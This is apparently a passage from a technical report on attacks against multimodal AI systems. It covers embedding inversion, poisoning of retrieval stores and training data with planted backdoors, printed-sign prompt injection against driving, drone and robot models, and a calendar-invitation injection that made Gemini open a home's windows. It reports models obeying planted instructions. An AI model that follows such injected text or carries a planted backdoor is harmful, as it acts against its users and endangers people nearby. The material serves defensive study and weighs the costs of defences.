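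ALGEN, from Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, starts with the attacker's own embedding model and public text. The attacker trains a generator to turn that model's embeddings back into sentences, and then needs only a way to convert stolen embeddings into the attacker's format. A matrix W does this, much as a formula converts coordinates from one map grid to another. Given some texts for which the attacker has both versions, the best W is the one that minimises

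‖E_A − E_V W‖²

where E_V holds the victim's embeddings and E_A the attacker's. Ordinary least squares solves this in one step. With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored about 41 on two OpenAI models on Rouge-L, a 0-to-100 measure of how much of the wording two texts share in the same order. Vec2Text stayed below 20 with the same amount of data. The abstract says that a single leaked pair is enough for a "partially successful" attack, but the score there was about 10, and random numbers in place of the embedding scored 7.

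*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes an attack that needs no training for the victim's embedding model. An ordinary language model generates possible continuations of a sentence, and the software embeds each one and keeps those closest to the stolen embedding. The attacker needs only query access to the embedding model. Because the software ranks candidates by embedding similarity, not fluency, the recovered text may have the right meaning but not the exact words.

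*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) presents an attack that needs no queries to the embedding model after training. The attacker trains a model on two million embedded texts. To recover a text, the model starts from a row of blanks and fills in all positions together over several rounds. A provider watching for suspicious queries would therefore see none during the attack itself. The headline figure of 81.3 percent of tokens correct was measured on texts the model had trained on, which Xiao discloses in the paper but not in the web post about it. The best rate of exact recovery was 13.1 percent. The method has no correction loop, so it never checks whether its output matches the stolen embedding.

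*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compared the published reconstruction attacks and found that all of them need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked pairs of inputs and embeddings. If an insurer uses a commercial embedding model, any attacker can get access to it by opening an account.

### What a picture's embedding gives away

An attacker may be able to learn what a photo shows from a single embedding, even though the embedding holds too little to restore the photo. Chen, Xu and colleagues applied the ALGEN conversion to image embeddings from Google's Gemini, Cohere, Nomic and CLIP. They looked up the nearest descriptive tags, such as "man rides horse", and had a language model write a caption from them. They also had an image generator draw a rough picture from the converted embedding and a vision-language model list what the picture showed.

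When the conversion was fitted on 10,000 pairs, the rough pictures alone recovered nearly half the objects in the originals. The general scene came through well, scoring about 0.75 to 0.88 out of 1, but exact relations between objects scored below 0.1 with some models. The test pictures were everyday scenes from public collections. In the insurer's case, I expect a thief could learn that a photo shows a damaged car outside a house, but could not read the number plate.

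*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a method for reconstructing faces from the embeddings that face-recognition systems store to tell people apart.

Scanned documents leak far more, because the strongest search tools for them store one embedding for each small patch of the page. In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) attacked a tool that stores an average of 1,241 embeddings per page. Each embedding has 320 numbers, so a page has about 130 times as many numbers as a single Gemini embedding. The embeddings are stored in reading order, so their positions on the page are known. The team trained an image generator on 683,000 public pages, then used it to reconstruct 2,000 pages outside the training set from their embeddings alone.

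The redrawn pages contained 47 percent of the original words and 45 percent of the numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. Copying the most similar training page would have given 23 and 15 percent. In part of one statistical table, which the team picked as an example, 59 of 60 figures were right, and the other had changed from 58 to −53. An attacker cannot tell which figures are wrong, although the team suggests that redrawing a page several times and keeping what stays the same might help.

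The same attack recovered only 8 percent of the words from a second tool's embeddings, fewer than copying a similar page would have. The embeddings could still be matched to the page they came from in 70 percent of cases.

### When strangers run parts of the model

Some projects split a large model across many people's computers because no single machine has enough memory. Each participant runs a few layers and passes the intermediate results on. Like embeddings, these results are lists of numbers that represent the user's picture. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a curious participant can use them to reconstruct the picture.

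The attacker first has to find the part of the stream that belongs to the image. The markers before and after an image keep almost the same values whatever surrounds them, so the attacker sends their own request, notes the markers' values and looks for them in other people's requests. This worked every time on three of four model families. A small network, trained on the attacker's own images, then turns each list of numbers into one patch of the image, and further networks smooth the joins. Luo and colleagues estimate that the 50,000 queries for training data would cost less than $20.

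The first method recovered recognisable 64 × 64 pixel thumbnails, which were sharpest when the attacker's layers came early in the model. When those layers came later, a second method that guides an image generator still produced pictures of the right kind of thing, but often arranged wrongly. Both attacks worked less well when the target pictures differed from the training pictures. The team simulated all participants on one server.

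Enlarging the same pictures so that one model used 324 lists of numbers for each instead of 4 cut the average pixel error in the reconstructed images by almost half. Higher resolution makes image-scaling attacks harder, as calculated earlier, but here it helps the attacker recover the image.

An insurer that rents a whole server is not exposed in this way, but it should ask about this risk before buying cheap capacity from a network of strangers. Encryption can't easily protect data on such a network. Luo and colleagues cite a system that takes about 14 minutes per token to run a modestly sized model on encrypted data.

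### Copies that outlive the originals

Inversion matters most where the embeddings are stored apart from the files. Many databases keep each passage of text beside its embedding so that the model can read the passage, and a thief who steals such a database can read the text without inverting the embeddings. According to Liu and colleagues, an intruder gets only the embeddings from a hosted database that points to files in separate, better-protected storage, or from snapshots or backups of the index.

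Suppose the insurer lets only the injury team open medical reports but lets every claims handler search the index. Anyone who can export the index can then get an approximate copy of the reports, regardless of the permissions on the originals. Deleting a report also leaves an approximate copy behind if its embeddings remain in the index or a backup. Changing the embedding model requires a new index, because embeddings from different models can't be compared, and the company can easily forget to delete the old one. Someone who stole a copy in 2023 can use any attack published since then to recover data from it.

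Sharing a database raises the risk further. If the partner garages' estimates are in the same index as the insurer's, a search compares the query with all of them unless the software filters by owner. If the software omits that filter even once, a garage can see its competitors' prices without inverting any embeddings. Someone with a copy of the index can also test whether it contains a particular document by embedding the document and looking for a match.

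### What each defence costs

Adding random noise to each embedding is the simplest protection. Morris and colleagues found that noise of size 0.01 per number lowered search quality by 2 percent and cut the reconstruction score to 13 percent of its original value. That looks like a bargain, but they called it a basic check, and their attack depends on tiny differences to find the exact words. For an embedding of length 1 with 768 numbers, the similarity between the noisy and the original version is still about

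1 / √(1 + 768 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.96

so an attack that only wants the meaning has plenty left. Chen, Xu and Bjerva tried several established defences against ALGEN and found none effective.

I think it is close to unavoidable that embeddings reveal what a record is about, because an index that can find claims about whiplash has to keep embeddings that show which claims are about whiplash. Noise can hide the wording, but hiding the subject would stop the search from working. *TrustCLIP* (2026), which trains image features to resist reconstruction, points out that many defences were judged by whether a classifier could still guess a person's attributes, which doesn't measure how much an image generator can reconstruct.

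Embeddings can be secretly transformed without breaking search. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes a scheme that multiplies stored embeddings and queries by a secret factor. If the factor is a single number, a thief can undo it by rescaling every embedding to length 1. A secret rotation matrix would be harder to guess, but ALGEN's least-squares step finds such a matrix from about a thousand texts paired with their embeddings.

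For page images, Liu and colleagues measured two cheap measures. Pooling merges similar embeddings into one, and shuffling stores them in random order.

| Stored index | Words recovered | Source page identified | Search quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 47.4% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Pooled, one third as many | 7.6% | 1.1% | 99.2% |
| Pooled, one ninth as many | 8.1% | 0.5% | 97.8% |
| Shuffled | 8.4% | 3.8% | 100% |
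| Shuffled, attacker restores the order | 23.1% | 93.5% | 100% |

Shuffling the embeddings failed as a defense because each one still carries traces of its position. Pooling resisted the attack and also saves storage, so it is worth using, but the team did not try to recover the page positions of pooled embeddings, and a better attack may recover more.

Ordinary encryption of the stored files does not reduce search quality, and it makes a stolen disk or backup useless without the key. It does not stop an intruder who logs in to the running database, which has to decrypt the embeddings to compare them. Databases that compare embeddings without decrypting them avoid this problem but are slower.

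That leaves access control. Elaasar and Lopes, and Liu and colleagues, recommend protecting embeddings as strictly as the original documents. This doesn't alter the embeddings, but if it is done carelessly, searches can return too few results. If a claims handler is allowed to see one claim in ten, and the software fetches the ten nearest matches before removing the forbidden ones, about one remains on average. Filtering before the search avoids this, provided that each embedding carries its file's current permissions and claim number. The insurer needs the claim number anyway to find the embeddings when a driver asks for deletion.

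## Can one planted image change what a company's AI finds and says?

An attacker can misuse the insurer's search index by adding a file and waiting for the search software to fetch it, without stealing anything. This is a form of poisoning, security researchers' term for planting content in a searchable store or in training data so that a model later behaves as the attacker wants.

A model that uses retrieval-augmented generation answers from whatever the search returns, so a planted item can influence the answer if it ranks high enough among the genuine ones. Some systems search photos by their embeddings and others by model-written captions. Some companies now store a screenshot of every document page, because text extraction tends to lose charts and tables. A vision-language model then reads the screenshots that the search returns.

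### Two conditions

Suppose a claims handler asks what the insurer pays for a new rear door, and someone has planted a false price list. The false page does harm only if the software fetches it for that question and the model then repeats the false price. Let q be the question, K the store, I′ the planted item and E the embedding model. If the software passes on the k closest items, the retrieval condition is

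sim(E(q), E(I′)) > sim(E(q), E(I)) for all but at most k − 1 of the other items I in K

and the generation condition is

G(q, the k items fetched) = a*

where G is the model that answers and a* is the answer the attacker wants. The attack's overall success rate is the chance of meeting the first condition times the chance of meeting the second once the item has been fetched.

PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on text-only systems, introduced these two conditions. It met the first by copying the question into the planted text, as *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) explains. This works only if the attacker can predict the question. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that most published attacks on multimodal retrieval assume the attacker can, and it studies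 the harder case in which the attacker doesn't know the question.

### Pictures that come with their own text

*Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on two stores of image-text pairs, one with 481,782 pairs and the other with 335,135. For each store, the team chose 50 questions, each also a photo with text, and planted five pairs per question. The software fetched the top three pairs for each question. The attacker knew the questions but could not inspect the store or query the model.

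The simplest version of the attack also required no access to the search model. The attacker used the question's own photo in each planted pair, since no other picture could match it more closely. The text repeated the question and added a false description that GPT-4o had revised until it led to the wrong answer. Across eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack produced the attacker's answer on average 98 percent of the time with the larger store and 94 percent with the smaller one.

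A human reviewer might notice a photo of the White House described as Buckingham Palace. To make the mismatch less obvious, the team had an image generator draw a picture that matched the false text, then changed its pixels slightly until the embedding of the image and text together was close to the question's. This method required full access to the search model and succeeded 90 and 86 percent of the time.

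In both versions, the picture mainly helped the entry get fetched, while the text influenced the model's answer. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) describes an attack that changes only the captions. A system that gives its model the pictures without their texts would be much harder to attack in these ways.

Most strangers could not carry out this attack, because they would need to know the question's photo in advance and cannot guess what a driver will upload next year. A claimant planning two claims could, because they would supply both the planted photo and the later one.

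### A page that looks unchanged

Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, attacked stores of page screenshots, where there is no separate text to manipulate. They used two collections of 1,000 and 1,538 pages and planted a single page. It started as an ordinary page, and the team adjusted each pixel value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, using the same kind of gradient steps as other adversarial perturbations. The quantity they minimised combines the two conditions:

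L = λ_R · L_R + λ_G · L_G

L_R falls as the page's embedding moves closer to the target question and further from other questions. L_G falls as the model's output gets closer to the attacker's answer for the target question and to the correct answers for the others. The weights λ_R and λ_G balance the two terms, and the team gave retrieval twice the weight of generation.

When the attacker had copies of both models in the system, the planted page always ranked first for its target question in the 1,000-page collection if the search used CLIP. It ranked first in 40 to 80 percent of runs with ColPali and GME, two newer models built or tuned for finding documents. Each setting had only five runs, so these figures are rough.

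An attacker without the right models did much worse. Pages computed on different models never reached the top five. The team also had commercial image generators draw misleading pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pages often ranked first but barely moved the answer towards the attacker's. GPT-5's pages moved it further but ranked first in only 20 to 40 percent of runs. The team attributes this partial success to the legible text on the pages, which makes the method close to forging a document.

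The team also tried to make one page that would rank first for every question and make the model reply "I will not reply to you!" With CLIP, the page ranked first for at least 90 percent of new questions. With ColPali and GME it never did, so a company could have blocked this version of the attack by replacing CLIP, an old embedding model. The answering models had only about 2 to 4 billion parameters. Shereen and colleagues did not test larger ones, but they expect them to be vulnerable too because results were similar across the sizes they tried.

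### A photo with one detail altered

In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the most limited attacker, who could plant only one image per question, controlled no text, and knew nothing about the models in the system. The attacker takes a genuine photo that answers the question and edits the relevant detail. For a question about the colour of the downpipes on a pub in Chester, the planted photo shows the pub with black pipes instead of red ones. One model plans the edit, an image editor carries it out, and a model then checks that the result supports the wrong answer. The first attempt passed this check for 73 percent of 6,046 questions. The success rates below cover only images that passed, which is reasonable because an attacker can discard failures before planting them.

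The edit meets both conditions. The photo still shows the pub, so its embedding barely changes, and a caption written for the index probably will not mention the downpipes. The question then directs the model to the altered part.

Liang and colleagues tested 1,260 such photos in stores of up to 30,000 everyday pictures, with software that gave the model only the closest match. In the largest stores, the planted photo ranked first 57 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the store and the search method. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gave the attacker's answer in about 70 percent of cases when they received the planted photo. Counting both steps, the attack succeeded in 40.2 to 65.4 percent of cases.

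Even when a model had answered correctly without any picture, the planted one changed its answer to the attacker's 62.4 percent of the time. This is hard to train away because companies add retrieval so that the model will rely on their records over what it learned in training. Colour changes worked best, at 87 percent, followed by swapped objects at 83 percent. Changes to the number or position of objects worked a little over half the time. A fraudster who wants a scratched door to look clean, or a silver car to look blue, would be making the easier kind of edit.

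These rates may be too high for a real archive. The test stores contained general photos of people, animals and streets, so a planted picture of a particular pub probably had few similar pictures to compete with. If the archive also held the genuine photo, the software might rank the nearly identical planted one second. With the weakest of the captioning models, the planted photo's chance of ranking first also fell from 81 to 57 percent as one store grew from 1,000 to 30,000 pictures.

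### The check that text offered

If a planted document is text, the operator can search the store for a suspicious phrase, compare the new document with older ones, and have software check its claims. A page stored only as a picture has no extracted text to search or compare. The operator can restore much of this checking by running text recognition only for the filter, as the insurer could do with scanned estimates. Text recognition doesn't help with an edited photo, because the false claim isn't written down.

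Liang and colleagues measured this difference on 180 planted photos. A detector for forged images flagged 3.9 percent of them. Having a model caption each photo and checking the caption for hidden commands and factual errors blocked 22.8 percent. The same text check blocked every entry made with PoisonedEye, an older attack that relies on written commands, and often blocked two other attacks that state the falsehood in words.

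Defences are also further along for text stores than for multimodal ones. In one test, *RAGSentinel* (2026) reports that filtering the retrieved documents cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 38 to 3 percent. *DSPrompt* (2026) states that defences at the search stage "remain extremely limited" for multimodal stores, and proposes one that pushes planted entries down the ranking.

### Who can add a file?

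A planted image adds little to the risk from insiders, because anyone who can add documents to a company's records can already mislead it. A dishonest employee who edits the price list will fool colleagues whether or not they use AI. The usual remedy of limiting who may edit the list still applies.

The reply is weaker where outsiders supply records as part of normal business. Drivers send claim photos, garages send invoices, customers attach screenshots to support tickets, and some companies fill their data stores with pages crawled from the web. Liu and colleagues describe a seller who uploads a product image and description to a shopping site. Shereen and colleagues describe an outsider who puts a page in a public source that the company collects. *DenialRAG* (2026) argues that a single planted document is the realistic case, since an attacker may be able to edit one public paragraph or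 create one indexed page but not coordinate several.

Retrieval can also bring a doctored photo from the shared archive into another driver's claim. The insurer could record who sent each file and keep prices and policy rules in a separate store that only a few employees can change. It could also accept a claimant's photos as evidence only in that person's own claims. But the company built the archive to compare damage across claims, which also helps it catch fraud, and this last rule would limit those comparisons. To keep them possible, the insurer could let employees search everything while the payment agent sees only the current claim and the staff-controlled store.

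### What the other defences cost

Liu and colleagues tested changes to how the search works, using 20 questions on their larger store. These changes weakened the attacks but also made the system much worse at answering ordinary questions.

| How the software searches | Attack success, question's own photo | Attack success, adjusted picture | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo and text together | 100% | 95% | 95% |
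| Photo only | 85% | 60% | 35% |
| Text only | 40% | 75% | 15% |
| Both separately, results merged | 85% | 65% | 60% |

Deleting exact duplicates took little computation and cut the success rate of the copied-photo version from 98 to 54 percent, because only one of its five identical pictures remained. An attacker could avoid this by changing one pixel in each copy. Cleaning every image in the smaller store with a generative model took about 23 hours on four GPUs. It made the adjusted pictures considerably less effective, but it also lowered the share of correct answers from 82 to 70 percent when there was no attack.

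Fetching more items weakens the effect of a single planted one. In Liang and colleagues' test, going from one photo to three lowered the steering rate only from 70.6 to 63.1 percent. When Shereen and colleagues increased the number of pages fetched from one to five, an attacker who had planned for five could still succeed against CLIP. The same preparation failed against ColPali and GME, a better result for defenders than the team's summary suggests.

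Shereen and colleagues also had a second model judge whether the answer fitted the question and the pages. Two of the three judges caught almost every attack. An attacker who optimised the page against a particular judge could get past it, but the other judges still caught the page. The researchers count this defence as a failure, but a company that keeps its choice of judge secret would retain much of the benefit.

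Another method produces a separate answer from each fetched page and takes a vote, which should expose a single planted page. This takes longer and assumes that several pages contain the answer. In the 1,000-page collection, only one page was relevant to each question, so a vote among five pages could reject the correct page along with the planted one.

Other proposals consider how trustworthy each source is. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes methods that add a source's authority to its search score. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) describes a method that compares the model's own knowledge with answers based on text alone and on text with images, then selects which to trust. The insurer would gain more from source scores, because a model's training doesn't cover whether a particular door was already dented.

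### Planting pairs in training data

The insurer probably did not train the model that embeds its photos. The captioned pictures used to train CLIP and similar models come from web crawls, usually without human review, so anyone who publishes a captioned picture online might contribute to the next training set.

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) first showed that an attacker can make a model misclassify a chosen picture by planting copies of it in the training data. They trained CLIP-style models on 3 million captioned images, including several copies of one picture with different captions that all named the same wrong object. The captions vary because training can reduce the mismatch by moving either the picture's embedding or the captions' embeddings. With many different captions, moving the picture's embedding is easier, which is what the attacker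 wants. With three planted pairs, the model had a 40 percent chance of misclassifying the picture as the chosen object.

They also planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a trigger appears. They put the trigger, a small checkerboard patch, on 300 different images and gave them all captions for the same object. The trained model labeled new pictures with the patch as that object half the time.

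Two years later, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how to get pictures into an existing collection. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses and captions, so everyone who trains on them downloads the pictures again. Some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can serve any picture from the old address. For $60, the team could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The buyer cannot change the captions, so they have to look for domains whose captions suit the attack.

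Publishing a cryptographic hash of each image lets the downloader detect a swap, but the check also rejects images that a website has only resized. Six of the ten collections the team examined adopted such checks. In 2023 the team knew of no real attack on a web-scale collection.

### How few items are enough?

A more recent attack, *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), improves the captions by making their background details fit the false label too. In a training set of 1 million pairs, 35 planted captions per picture caused the intended mistake for 23 of 24 pictures. Three defences applied during or after training lowered the success rate from 96 percent to between 64 and 75 percent. One of them, SafeCLIP, worked better against a backdoor triggered by a rare word. With SafeCLIP, the trigger brought up the attacker's kind of image first 30 percent of the time, down from 93 percent.

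It is unclear how these numbers grow with the size of the collection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 planted documents created a backdoor in every text model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In a related test with a different backdoor, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

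Carlini and Terzis's results for images suggest the opposite. Fifteen planted pairs among 15 million worked 20 percent of the time, half as often as three among 3 million, although the two collections also differed in other ways. The models in their study and in Yao and colleagues' study used a small image encoder and were trained on at most 15 million pairs, whereas the original CLIP was trained on 400 million. These studies have not shown that a few dozen pairs would affect a model trained at that scale.

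Web filters also remove much of what an attacker plants. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many public comments would end up in the training data of a text model. They found comments on 3.4 percent of crawled pages, 71.9 percent of the comments they inserted survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of those passed the quality filters:

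0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which is possible with automated posting. The team simulated the comments on stored copies of pages. It measured the effect only on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and instruction training removed most of the effect in the larger of these models. The estimate does not cover image-caption pairs, which go through different filters.

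*BadCLIP++* (2026) describes a second path that doesn't require access to the original training data, in which an attacker trains a model with a backdoor and publishes it for others to download. The insurer could also expose itself by training a downloaded model further on its own claims, because claims datasets are much smaller than the original training data and outsiders supplied much of their content. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that a backdoor came close to 100 percent success with ten altered examples on SLAKE, a small medical dataset, and with about 1,500 on FashionIQ, a larger set of clothing images.

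Planted training examples can also expose other people's data. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) targeted 100 private records among 200,000 training examples for three vision-language models, and planted 100 examples for each record. The chance of extracting a targeted record rose from 1–7 percent to 98 percent, while the models' general accuracy stayed the same, so an ordinary quality test would not have revealed the change. The 10,000 planted examples made up 5 percent of the dataset, and the models had no more than 7 billion parameters. A single claimant could hardly supply that many examples, but a partner garage that sends the insurer thousands of estimates a year might.

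## What happens when models read cameras, microphones and sensors?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker had to get a file, a link or a phone call to the insurer. A live camera removes that need. Software sends frames from the camera to a vision-language model with a standing question, such as whether the path ahead is clear. Any words in view become part of the same input as the question, so an attacker can try to change the answer by holding up a printed sign, without an account, an email address or network access. Anyone within earshot of a microphone can do the same by speaking.

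Older camera software had a narrower weakness. In 2018, researchers altered stop signs so that a program misread them, but altering a sign can only make that kind of program put it in the wrong category, not follow instructions written on it.

### Signs that redirect drones and cars

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested printed commands against three systems:

- A drone in trouble has to pick the safer of two rooftops, and the sign is on the dangerous one.
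- A driving system called DriveLM chooses an action from six camera views, for example while pedestrians cross in front of the car.
- A drone with a tracking program called CloudTrack searches for a particular police car, and the sign is on a different car.

The landing and tracking scenes came from simulators. The driving scenes were real street photos to which the team added signs digitally.

To make a sign, a language model first proposes short commands, tries them on the target model and uses the failures to suggest better ones. A search program then tries combinations of phrase and colour, and concentrates on those that do best. It looks for the sign π that maximises

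Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ ]

Here g adds the sign to image Iᵢ, f is the model's answer given its task prompt p, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The sum covers many images, so the sign has to work from more than one viewpoint. In the landing test, signs made for a single image succeeded 84 percent of the time on that image but 48 percent on new images.

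The fairest results come from images the search did not use. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer, with and without a sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5 8B, no sign | InternVL2.5 8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Object tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

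Even with no sign in view, InternVL, a small open model, gave the dangerous answer in a third of the driving cases, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. On the images used to design the signs, the highest rate was 92.5 percent. The paper's conclusion gives this as 93 percent, and its introduction gives 95.5 percent, which its tables do not support.

In the physical test, a small robot car had another parked in front of it, so the right command was to stop. The team printed the signs on paper, put them on the parked car or beside it, and varied the lighting and positions. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 88 percent of cases with the sign on the parked car and 93 percent with the sign beside it, compared with 4 percent without a sign. InternVL's rates were 54 and 42 percent, compared with 17 percent without a sign. These rates seem to measure how often the models gave the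 wrong command rather than how often the cars collided, because the team evaluated the attack on photos of the scene.

GPT-4o's explanations are odd. One included the risk that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but ended with the conclusion that, based on the sign, moving forward seemed safe. Wording mattered more than appearance, but both helped. In the landing test with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours worked 26 percent of the time, signs with poor words in optimised colours 6 percent, and signs with both well-chosen words and optimised colours 73 percent. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, and bystanders might not understand them.

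These attackers had some advantages. They could query the target model in advance and knew the instructions that the operator had given it.

### Distance, angle and light

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who knows the target system's name but never interacts with the system and does not know what its user will ask. In a small trial with four chatbots, a printed command worked on all of them when it was addressed to the right name and failed on all of them when it was addressed to the wrong one.

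The team tested ten models in simulators and then six on a real wheeled vehicle, which navigated in an office, in a building and on an outdoor road. In the vehicle tests, the printed commands succeeded 80 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the model. An attack counted as a success if the target word appeared in the model's answer. The team then changed one condition at a time, and the ranges below cover the six models.

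| Condition | Easiest for the attacker | Hardest for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 metre: 81–99% | 5 metres: 5–36% |
| Viewing angle | Head-on: 67–99% | 60 degrees: 3–31% |
| Blur from movement | Smooth floor: 67–99% | Rough grass: 25–55% |
| Light | Daytime: 61–100% | Night: 55–97% |

Distance weakened the attack, but darkness barely did. The paper also calls the attack "highly robust" to viewing angle, which is true up to about 20 degrees but clearly false at 60.

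Signs work less well from farther away largely because their share of the frame falls with the square of the distance. A sign that fills 13 percent of the frame at one metre fills about half a percent at five. In the simulated city, signs that filled 3 percent of the frame worked at most 8 percent of the time. An attacker can compensate by printing a larger sign or by placing it on the vehicle's route, where the camera will come closer. A fixed camera high on a wall is therefore a harder target than a delivery robot.

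*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on smart glasses, whose wearers may rely on a model to describe what is in front of them. In one scenario, a person with impaired vision asks whether it is safe to walk on, and a notice near a staircase tells the model to say that the ground is flat. Other attacks used foreign-language text that the wearer cannot read or fluorescent text that people rarely notice. The study tested 12 models and used photos taken with such glasses in more than 200 real places. The highest success rates were 96 percent in simulated settings and 60 percent in real ones.

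The models Ling and Burbano tested are all old, and developers have trained newer ones to resist planted instructions. I would therefore trust the effects of distance, angle and blur more than the absolute rates, because a newer model still has to read a sign before it can follow it.

### A note on the workbench

Robots in warehouses and kitchens work close to the objects they handle, so distance offers them little protection. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed one of 20 printed notes on a table with three baskets and photographed the scene from above. Models used the photos to plan how a robot arm would put fruit in the blue basket, but no arm carried out the plans.

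GPT-4o followed the notes in 27.0 percent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4 percent and Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, in 5.0 percent. A note reading "Have a nice day!" never caused an error. The results are less precise than one would expect from the full study's 5,670 trials. The team ran each combination of note, layout and command ten times at the setting that makes a model's answers most repeatable, so the attacks covered only 180 different situations per model.

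Generic labels such as "Default fruit basket" never worked, but notes that claimed to come from an operator, the system or a safety rule worked in 57 to 80 percent of trials on the two commercial models. Giving the robot a fuller instruction made the notes more effective. Gemini followed them 21 percent of the time when the command only said to put a fruit in the blue basket, and 41 percent when it spelled out the whole sorting rule. The team's explanation is that a note can rewrite a rule only if the robot has been given one.

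In 99.9 percent of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The model had read the note and deferred to it. Qwen did better mainly because it gave less attention to the notes, and larger lettering might remove that advantage.

The team also tried three defences. Telling the model to ignore any text in the scene cut the attack success rate to 6.7 percent for GPT-4o and 0.3 percent for Gemini. A second call that checked the plan against the original command brought the rates to 4.1 and 2.9 percent, respectively. Software that found all text in the photo and painted over it stopped every attack on all three models.

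### Why a robot cannot ignore every sign

Painting over all text works when a robot sorts plastic fruit, but a robot that sorts medicines has to read the labels. One note in the experiment said the blue basket was disabled, and a colleague would write the same thing if the basket were broken.

The conflict is sharper in driving, where a car must obey a "Road Closed" sign that contradicts its passenger but must not obey a billboard that says "TURN RIGHT", even though both are text in the same camera frame. In tests by Ling and colleagues, masking all text gave the strongest protection but removed the signs that a navigation system needs. Masking only suspicious keywords kept the useful signs but let through many attacks that did not need those keywords.

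In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (April 2026), Chang, Xue and colleagues tested seven models for two errors an agent can make, following misleading text and ignoring helpful text. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading texts, so it would have scored perfectly on an evaluation that counted only successful attacks. But it also followed only 3.7 percent of the helpful texts, although it could read them.

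The team's remedy calls the model three times. In the first call, the model lists all text and symbols in the picture without acting on them. In the second, it compares this list with the user's request and some safety rules for the setting, and decides whether the text is helpful or misleading. In the third, it makes the plan, ignoring misleading text but letting helpful text override the user's request.

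For an image-editing agent built on GPT-4o, the results with simple overlaid text were as follows.

| Defence | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 55.9% |
| Flag and remove all instructions in the picture | 0% | 0% |
| List, judge, then plan | 1.1% | 99.0% |

The first two steps are both necessary. When the team used the listing step without the judging step, the share of misleading texts that Gemini followed rose from 5.5 to 36.0 percent. This fits the earlier finding that models are more likely to follow an instruction on a scanned page once software has transcribed it.

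The table's results come from photo editing, where the helpful texts were copyright notices and requests not to change the picture. There is much less evidence from the physical world. The team showed one real robot arm that left a toy alone because of a wet-paint warning and later ignored an irrelevant phrase in an artwork. In a driving example, the car stopped for the closed road and drove past the billboard, but the scenes were edited street photos. The method was weak against noise computed from the model itself, with 34 to 56 percent of misleading instructions still getting through.

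Three calls also take longer than one. If each took half a second, a car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel about 21 metres before the plan was ready, compared with 7 metres for a single call.

A more basic problem is that the second call checks whether a sign makes sense but cannot determine who put it there. A forged "Road Closed" sign makes sense, and because text judged helpful overrides the user, a good forgery would stop the car. Human drivers have the same problem, and society deals with it mostly by punishing people who tamper with road signs. Burbano and colleagues point out that checking the source of an instruction works in a closed group, such as a household sharing a smart speaker, but fails on a public street, where a stranger with a hand-held sign may be directing traffic around an accident. They conclude that the machine has to check whether an instruction is appropriate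 to its surroundings and its mission.

### A calendar invitation that opened a window

The best-known attack on household devices through an AI assistant used ordinary calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, not a camera. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants this way, using their own accounts and a home with a connected boiler, windows and lights.

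The attack on the home worked in these steps:

1. The attacker sends an invitation whose title contains an instruction. The attacker needs only the victim's email address and calendar settings that let the invitation in.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. A calendar agent fetches them and passes the titles to the central model.
3. The instruction tells the central model to wait until the victim says something ordinary, such as "thanks".
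4. The victim thanks Gemini, and the central model has the Google Home agent open the windows or switch on the boiler.

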